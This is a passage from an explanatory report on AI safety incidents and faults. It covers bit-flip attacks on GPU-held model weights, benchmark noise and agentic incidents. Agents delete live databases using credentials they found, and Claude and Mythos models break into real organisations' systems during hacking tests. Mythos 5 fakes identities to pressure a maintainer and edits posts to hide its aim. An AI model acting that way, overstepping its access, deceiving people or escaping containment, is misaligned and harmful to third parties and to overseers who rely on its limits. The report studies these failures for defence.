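Monitoring the loss during training can miss errors with lasting effects. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected errors into different parts of the calculation while training two small models. Errors in the part that determines how much attention the model pays to each earlier token barely moved the loss at first, but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in several other parts caused large jumps in the loss that later training mostly erased. Each model had fewer than 140 million weights, and the experiments corrupted 100,000 values at a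 time in 1% of the training steps, so the effect may differ in size in large models with real faults.

As with stored weights, the damage depends on which bit flips, which *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) also points out. Xia and colleagues use this fact to protect the gradients. Very small numbers tend to have zeros in the important exponent bits, and flipping one of those zeros makes the number enormous. Multiplying the gradients by a suitable power of two beforehand turns more of those bits into ones, and flipping a one shrinks the number instead. This is safer because a gradient that is too small contributes little to the update, while one that is far too large can distort it.

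Other defences compare calculations that ought to agree. Large training runs usually keep several copies of the model that should stay identical. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regularly calculating a hash, a short fingerprint, of each copy's weights and checking that the hashes matched. This caught errors in arithmetic circuits, which error-correcting memory does not cover, as well as software bugs that made the copies diverge. It would miss a bug that corrupted every copy in the same way, because the hashes would still match.

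### Flipped bits in a GPU's memory

An attacker can also corrupt a model's weights by exploiting "Rowhammer", a weakness in memory chips. Very frequent access to some memory cells disturbs their neighbours and flips stored bits. Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to demonstrate it on a discrete Nvidia GPU, the A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested.

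In Lin and colleagues' scenario, the attacker and victim share one card, and its error-correcting memory is off. The victim runs one of five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Lin and colleagues tried four of the eight flips, made 50 attempts with each on every model, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips changed the top bit of a weight's exponent. They reduced the best model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1% or less, and the other models' accuracy fell just as low. The other two flips changed a bit in the mantissa and made practically no difference.

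The attack produced no flips on two other Nvidia cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080. It did not seriously damage models with 32-bit weights because none of the flips landed on the critical bit. A company that regularly tested the running model would also quickly notice a collapse to 0.1%. Subtler changes may be more dangerous. Researchers have found that language models with weaker safety training stop refusing harmful requests after fewer bit flips. This is an interaction in the strict sense because the harm from the memory fault depends on how well developers trained the model.

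The obvious remedy was error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can correct one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. In a July 2025 security notice, Nvidia recommended turning this feature on. According to Lin and colleagues, doing so slows machine-learning tasks by 3 to 10% and takes up about 6.5% of the card's memory. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* noted at the time that future attacks that flip more bits might defeat it.

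In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) at the same university went further and gained control of a card's entire memory, again with error correction off. They then altered a mathematical library used by models on the card, and the models' accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. The weights stayed intact, so comparing them with a clean copy would not have revealed the attack. The team also found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with error correction off by default.

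In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) confirmed the warning about error correction. They produced 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on four Nvidia cards. In the sections of memory they tested, 387 blocks had two flipped bits, which error correction can detect but not repair, and two blocks had three, which it can miss. With error correction on, an A6000 had an unrepairable error about once an hour and needed a reset each time, but the researchers could still gain control of the machine.

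Error correction makes single flips harmless, but a determined attacker can cause enough flips to produce pairs in the same block. If flips land at random, the number of blocks with two of them grows roughly with the square of the total, so a hundred times as many flips gives about ten thousand times as many pairs. Error correction is still worth having, since it works well against rare, accidental flips and corrects the far more common single ones, but a risk assessment for these cards should no longer treat it as reliable protection against deliberate attack.

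### Infrastructure that changes test scores

A fault can also distort a model's test results. Benchmarks for AI agents are especially vulnerable because the agent works on a real computer, where it installs programs, runs them and tries again. If the computer runs out of memory, the agent fails the task.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much infrastructure affects agentic coding scores. Anthropic had run Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and its scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it briefly.

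Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The Claude model, the tasks and the software around them stayed the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest setting to 0.5% with no limit, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%. The success rate hardly changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway, so counting every crash as a lost success would have exaggerated the damage. Above that amount, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the agent could now use methods that the tighter limits had ruled out.

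One task required a statistical model. Some AI models began by installing a large collection of standard data-science software. When memory was tightly limited, the installation used it all up before they had written any of their solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. The amount of memory the tester provides therefore partly determines which AI model looks more capable on this task.

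The effect varies between benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic concludes that leads of less than 3 points deserve scepticism unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. It also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because of server traffic, but did not measure this.

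Scores also vary when the setup stays the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a version of SWE-bench. A score from one run per task could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. Small differences in the first few per cent of the tokens led to different ways of solving the problem. Chance can therefore shift a score by as much as Anthropic's most extreme change in resources did.

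Random variation and memory limits need different treatment. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of nine independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of a memory limit, because the limit affects all nine runs.

Terminal-Bench later recalibrated its tasks using Anthropic's method of running them with plenty of spare resources and then choosing settings that do not affect the scores. In version 4.0, every task has an eight-hour time limit, which the most advanced models rarely or never reach. This version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceeded the length limit. The update also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, so a higher score on version 4.0 than on 3.0 would not by itself show that a model had improved.

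### What this means for capability thresholds

AI companies use some test scores to decide whether a model has passed a capability threshold, a level of ability, for instance at hacking, above which the company has committed to stronger safeguards. An error of a few points matters mainly when a model is close to the threshold, because it can then change whether the company applies those safeguards.

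Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold for extra safeguards is a score of 50%, and that a model scores 47% under strict memory limits and 53% with none. If the company tests only under the strict limits, it will release the model without the extra safeguards. Nothing is wrong with the model, and the tester's only mistake was choosing memory limits that looked reasonable. But other people may then use the model on computers with no such limits.

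Crashes, timeouts and misrouted requests usually lower a capability score, so they tend to make a model look less dangerous than it is. A company can reduce this problem in its own tests by reserving hardware for them, but outside evaluators often have to use the public service, including any faults it has at the time. For example, anyone who tested Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's service on the afternoon of 31 August 2025 could have measured a weakened version of the model without knowing it.

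A business that plans to run an agent on a small server should test it on one. But a threshold concerns what a model could do for a capable user, so testers should keep adding time and memory until the score stops rising. If the score is still within a few points of the threshold, the cautious course is to treat the model as having crossed it. The threshold should specify the benchmark version and the resources, because the same 50% score reflects different levels of ability with and without strict resource limits.

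## AI agents with too much access

A faulty chip or server can make a model's output worse. The bad output takes effect only when an agent turns it into a command and another system carries it out, and the damage then depends largely on what the agent has permission to do.

### How an agent gets its power to act

To delete a file, a model writes a request to use a tool, and the software around the model runs the tool. If the tool needs another system, it presents a credential, and that system checks whether the credential is valid and whether it permits the action. The result is the same whether the credential is used by an engineer, a scheduled program, an agent or a thief who stole it.

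Sometimes an engineer issues an AI agent a credential for a particular job. A coding agent running on an engineer's computer may instead inherit all of the engineer's permissions, and it can often read any keys left in files there.

The standard security rule of least privilege is that each person or program should have only the permissions its job requires. Few organisations achieve this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where developers store code, which found that 99.8% had more access than they needed. The extra permissions remain because their holders rarely use them. An agent that takes over an engineer's account gets these permissions too, and it doesn't share the engineer's habit of leaving them unused.

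Two other barriers can prevent a bad decision from causing harm. One is an approval step, where the software pauses before certain actions until a person approves them. The other is a separate test environment, a copy of the system that engineers can break without affecting customers.

This separation depends on settings that can be wrong. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation failed to distinguish live resources from duplicates that it could safely delete. The agent erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Amazon's support staff helped him restore it. Grigorev wrote that he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent both make and carry out the changes.

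As with the shop's stray command, the damage from a mistaken deletion depends on these barriers. A deletion in a test environment may take an engineer an hour to rebuild, but a company can lose its records if the deletion happens on the live system and there is no usable backup.

Even by reading a file, an agent may not be able to tell how much harm deleting it would do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Three of the agents deleted an old-looking file that held the only copy of the live system's credentials. If another copy had existed, deleting the file would have been routine cleanup.

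### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, which was hosted by the cloud company Railway. The founder of PocketOS gave his account first (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and a Railway employee later gave another (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

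The agent was doing a routine task in the test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch, a minor infrastructure fault. If the agent had stopped and reported it, dealing with it would have taken someone a few minutes. But experiments by Jha and colleagues showed that ordinary errors make agents much more likely to take unsafe actions.

The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that held the database. Nobody had asked it to do this, so the fault at this point was in the model. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. A model's explanation is not a record of how it reached a decision, but this one is consistent with the command the agent sent. Looking up which environment used the volume, or asking Crane, would have stopped the sequence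 of failures.

Another written rule might not have stopped the agent. According to Crane, it already had safety rules from both Cursor and PocketOS. The rule it quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, unless the user requested them. The rule's literal wording did not cover storage volumes, although its purpose was obvious.

The agent needed a credential to carry out the deletion, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete data. Both the model and the infrastructure were at fault. The agent used a credential that nobody had given it for this job, and a powerful, long-lived token was stored where the agent could read it. The deletion would have failed if the token had expired, worked only for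 domains, or been stored out of the agent's reach.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious. They may partly be discussing different limits, since Abdelwahab's examples mostly restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do. A token created to manage the live project's domains, and limited to that project, might still have been able to delete the project's data.

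Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, then deleted the volume immediately. Crane puts the time at nine seconds. This was an infrastructure fault, and Railway had already built the remedy for its website, where users had 48 hours to undo a deletion. A Railway employee explains in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, that the 48-hour window did not apply to the API. The fault had therefore affected at least one other customer.

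Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, as Railway's documentation had warned: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. Losing the backups with the volume was another infrastructure fault. A recent backup in a separate account that the token could not access would have limited the loss to changes made since that backup.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

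Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery of PocketOS's data on 27 April. This safeguard worked, but PocketOS had not known it could rely on the copies, and its customers had already lost a weekend's normal business.

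Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to cover deletions made through the API and the deletion of backups. It also promised to make clearer what each token allows. The delay gives the owner two days to notice a deletion, but none of these changes makes an agent less likely to choose one. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

### The dispute over Kiro

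In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tools had caused outages at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to GeekWire's account of the story, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding agent, change an AWS system in mid-December 2025. Kiro deleted and recreated the system's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, also citing the newspaper, adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who operated them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval normally required for such changes.

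Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

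TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon did not confirm or deny in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment. There is also a dispute about a second incident, which Amazon says happened outside AWS.

If the newspaper is right about the deletion, both descriptions of the December outage can be true, because the outage required both causes. Kiro's command would have failed under a narrower role, and the overly broad role might have gone unnoticed for months if Kiro had chosen a less drastic plan. Each side named the cause it considered abnormal. Calling the cause "not AI" would be wrong only if that meant the agent's choice made no difference.

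How an organisation explains such an incident affects what it repairs. If it blames access controls, it will correct the overly broad role and add a reviewer, which also protects it from faulty scripts and tired engineers. But it may never measure how often its agents propose deleting live systems. An organisation that blames the AI may restrict the agent or change the model, and leave the broad role in place for the next person who uses it. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which helps with both problems because a reviewer can question the access and reject a bad plan.

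A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Nolan reports that an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor until somebody removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". Yet by Amazon's own account, the tool contributed to that incident, because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

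### What the remedies cost

Narrow credentials are the most direct remedy. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies settled for assigning permissions by job role because nobody could redo a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The paper concludes that this is feasible and that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however capable the model. However, narrowing an agent's own credential does little if the agent can find a broader one in a nearby file. In the PocketOS case, the agent obtained the domain token even though nobody had issued it to the agent.

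In addition to limits on the credential, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests restricting which tools an agent sees, which objects each tool may act on, how much data each tool returns and what powers the agent can pass to a sub-agent. The drawbacks are wrongly refused actions, delays and extra work for users, and the field has no agreed way to measure them. Software may also set the wrong limits when a task description is ambiguous.

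Refusals could provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent, since agents tend to improvise after errors. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) ran 544 simulated scenarios in which an agent could choose among three limited tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. The limited tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Six of 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool only five times, but switched to one 35 times after trying two limited tools.

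Neither instructions nor training reliably stopped agents from using more powerful tools than they needed. Instructions to prefer modest tools reduced the problem, but they worked less well once tools began to fail. Training one small model to refuse harmful requests cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its needless use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A company that tested only refusals would have thought the agent much safer. Training another small model specifically to avoid needless use of powerful tools reduced its rate from 64.9% to 27%. Removing a powerful tool that the job does not require is still more dependable than training the agent not to use it.

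Short-lived credentials limit the damage from forgotten files, because an agent that finds an expired token can't use it. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens and stores none on the user's disk. But credentials sometimes expire in the middle of legitimate work, which is also a risk, since a credential problem triggered the agent's actions at PocketOS.

Delayed deletion works even when every earlier barrier has failed. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab describes how Railway's software schedules a volume for removal at a later time. The company pays for two more days of storage and has to wait when it wants data gone. Somebody also has to notice the deletion in time. If an agent deleted a volume at six on Friday evening and nobody looked until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours would have passed and a 48-hour window would have closed. The delay also doesn't help if an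 agent overwrites records or sends them to the wrong person.

Separate backups also protect against overwriting, as long as the agent's credentials don't give access to them. They require storage and regular practice at restoring data, and any changes made since the last copy are lost. The evidence for backups and delayed deletion comes from individual cases such as PocketOS, as nobody seems to have compared companies with and without them. But both are simple and don't depend on the model's behaviour, so they need less experimental support than a new training method.

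The experimental evidence for requiring human approval is better. Qu and colleagues gave agents 500 harmless tasks, each designed to detect whether the agent did more than the user had asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code with its permission checks turned off, and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent program that asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, 74.8% against 69.9%. However, the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out, and the two programs differ in other ways, so asking for approval may not account for the whole gap.

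People also get tired of approval requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that users are likely to approve broad increases in access to get on with their work. In a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-written code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. It is therefore best to require approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo. Crane adds that the agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself, which can be ensured by, for example, sending it to a person's phone.

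No single company controls all these remedies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers limit permissions to the current task, that organisations using agents decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and that cloud platforms provide isolated environments for running agents. In the PocketOS case, Cursor was the agent developer, PocketOS was the organisation using the agent, and Railway was the cloud platform.

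### Would a careless person do the same damage?

A broader version of Amazon's point about "any developer tool" is the objection that a careless person with the same access could do just as much harm. The harm could be as severe, since Railway's API would have deleted the volume for anyone who held Crane's token, but this is little help in judging how likely the harm is.

Speed makes some difference, because an agent can go from a bad idea to an irreversible command before anyone watching can react. A person could send the same command just as quickly, but would first have to find a token and look up how to use it, which would allow time to reconsider. Many people would have used the website instead, where the 48-hour delay applied.

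Evidence on how often AI agents make mistakes is incomplete. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases, the highest rate in its results. Without results from engineers doing the same tasks, this rate can't be fairly compared with theirs. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder.

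Even if AI agents make mistakes at the same rate as people, they may cause more disasters because they may do far more work. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 changes to a live system is ruinous. An engineer who makes ten changes a week would cause a disaster about once every 19 years. An agent that makes 500 a week would cause two or three a year. Permissions that seemed safe for decades when people used them could lead to a disaster within months when an agent does.

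The predictability of agents is harder to judge. Abdelwahab argues that people know why they are running a command and tend to stop and ask for help after a mistake, while agents misjudge the stakes and carry on. His employer stood to benefit from that view, but experiments support part of it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used a needlessly powerful tool on business tasks but did so in 7.1% of infrastructure tasks, so a manager who had watched it only on business tasks would have trusted it too much.

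Wording also affects how often agents overstep. When Qu and colleagues removed a statement of what the agent was allowed to do, one model's rate of overstepping rose from zero to 17.1% on 76 tasks. On a larger and more varied set of tasks, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

Agents are in one respect easier to predict than people, because a company can test an agent with hundreds of traps before giving it access to anything valuable, and employees would not tolerate that. The results are useful only if the test uses the same tools, instructions and approval settings as the real job. Results for one agent also apply to every copy of it. Careless people tend to be careless in different ways, but if one team's agent responds to a failed login by looking for a credential with more access, other teams' agents may well do the same.

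## Cyber tests left connected to the internet

Testing an agent before giving it real access protects people only if the agent can't reach anything valuable during the test. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations while taking tests of their hacking ability. Both the test environment and the models' behaviour were at fault. Researchers replayed the events under altered conditions and compared several models, so there is better evidence of how much each fault contributed than in Amazon's dispute over Kiro, which concerned a single outage that nobody outside the company could rerun.

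### A test that depends on isolation

In a capture-the-flag test, the model gets a fictional scenario and a target machine that holds a secret piece of data, the "flag". It has to break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. AI companies use the results to judge what a model could do for an attacker and which safeguards it needs before release.

Released models usually run alongside classifiers, separate programs that look for hacking and block it. Testers switch these off because blocking the hacking would make the test impossible. Anthropic later ran the records of three tests through its released models' classifiers, which triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each record, probably because the instructions described an attack.

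That leaves two barriers between the model and the outside world: its safety training and the isolation of the test network. The training is a weaker barrier here than in ordinary use because the prompt asks the model to attack something, so the model has to work out which targets are allowed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that testing without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

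### Four incidents with one test supplier

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents across six runs.

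In August, staff preparing files for an outside review came across records the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported on 9 September that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

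All four took place in environments built by Irregular, an outside company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The open connection went unnoticed because the tests ran as usual and raised no alarm. The January incident was discovered about seven months later. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

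In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but the command failed because Anthropic's testing software was also misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it explored the network, entered a machine belonging to an outside party, changed that machine's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

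In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a flag at a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, then found the real company's website. It wrote that the site was real and carried on. It downloaded user records and deleted a user's account, and stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. The model attacked the same company in three other runs of the test. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop for that reason.

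Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, to get the fictional company to install it. Instead, 15 outside systems installed it within an hour, before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

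Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the model had found the flag. The model went looking for the machine and reached the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether this internet was real, decided that it was a sealed replica, and broke into a real company's neighbouring system. Later it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of bounds and stopped.

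In two of the four incidents, the target had stopped working before the model turned to outside systems. This fits experiments by Jha and colleagues, in which ordinary errors made agents far more likely to take unsafe actions.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model during a test. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been misled. Their instructions ruled out internet access, so they assumed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models, the research model, had stopped on its own.

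In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they said they believed. It now identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, or reading evidence selectively in a way that justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

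Much of the new evidence came from resampling. Researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the record, often after changing some of the text it reads, and count how often it takes the same action. Anthropic also interrupted the replays to ask the model questions.

One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could tell that the internet was real. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results that its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly made that judgement for 1% of its actions. The model could recognise real systems from these results, but it mostly failed to do so in the middle of the task.

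Mythos 5's answers also changed during the run. Just after it had committed to the upload, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, even though it had seen much more evidence of this.

If a mistaken belief had caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should have changed the behaviour. Anthropic tested this by replaying the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, with added signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%.

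The July explanation was still partly right. When the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. The model should have stopped on strong evidence rather than requiring certainty.

Reminders about the limits of the task lost much of their effect within three turns. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message saying that only the named systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the message came three turns earlier. In July, Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether. That may still be true, since a rule given at the start could prevent a model from ever going out of scope. But if reminders weaken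 this quickly, a model may not follow a rule it read 30 hours earlier.

The research model's decision to stop, July's most hopeful observation, came from one lucky run. Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, for up to ten actions each time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, about half of such runs would still be going after 120 more actions. If the chances were strongly correlated, some runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

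Opus 4.7's problem was instead about permission. When researchers interrupted it to ask whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to be on the company's system. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed how often it touched that system (67% of replays, against 69% without the record). A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, most of which was reading, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. A warning that the internet was real would therefore have made little difference to Opus 4.7, but a list of authorised targets might have prevented the incident.

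These methods have weaknesses. Replays often start from a record in which the model has already done something harmful, which may make it more likely to continue. The wording of a question affected the answer, and other AI models graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, and the conclusions above rest mostly on comparisons.

### A test with deliberate internet access

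The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident between 25 and 28 July 2026. It is a useful comparison because AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet, so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker, and nobody had told these models that they had no internet access.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Anthropic, by contrast, found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents.

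The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's general security monitoring had detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But nobody was watching the test itself as it ran, and by then some of the agents' activity was three days old.

All seven models had an open internet connection, but they took unsanctioned action at very different rates. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs.

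These runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI had isolated the runs from its other systems, but a public website connected the runs. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than nine independent runs would be.

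The comparison is also flawed because AISI misconfigured the task prompt in a number of runs, though the internet connection was intentional. The misconfiguration led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but says this does not fully explain the agent's behaviour, because it did the same in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed. AISI had also never told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told.

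*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the attack on the software project more closely. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary so that it can keep working within a limit on text length. In this run, the summary described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", so the model's later work started from an early misjudgement. Summaries can also have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 run, the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from almost zero to about 40% after the second summary.

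The AISI researchers made the wording neutral, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let Mythos 5 continue against simulated websites. With all 16 pieces in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 replays.

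Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such a file. The team found clearly invalid arguments only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training has favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they had no access to the training data and say their evidence is indirect.

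The false statement about internet access was probably not the main cause of the trouble. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 was given no such statement, but it still mistook real people for part of an exercise and attacked them.

### Repeating the tests in simulation

A handful of incidents is too few to estimate how often a model would behave like this, so both organisations built tests in which another AI model simulates the network and the internet. Anthropic's capture-the-flag version had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In separate tests, Anthropic measured how often models tried to get past the boundary of their test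 environment during ordinary programming work.

AISI used 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag (Anthropic) | Tried to cross the test boundary (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | not tested |
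| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | not tested |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

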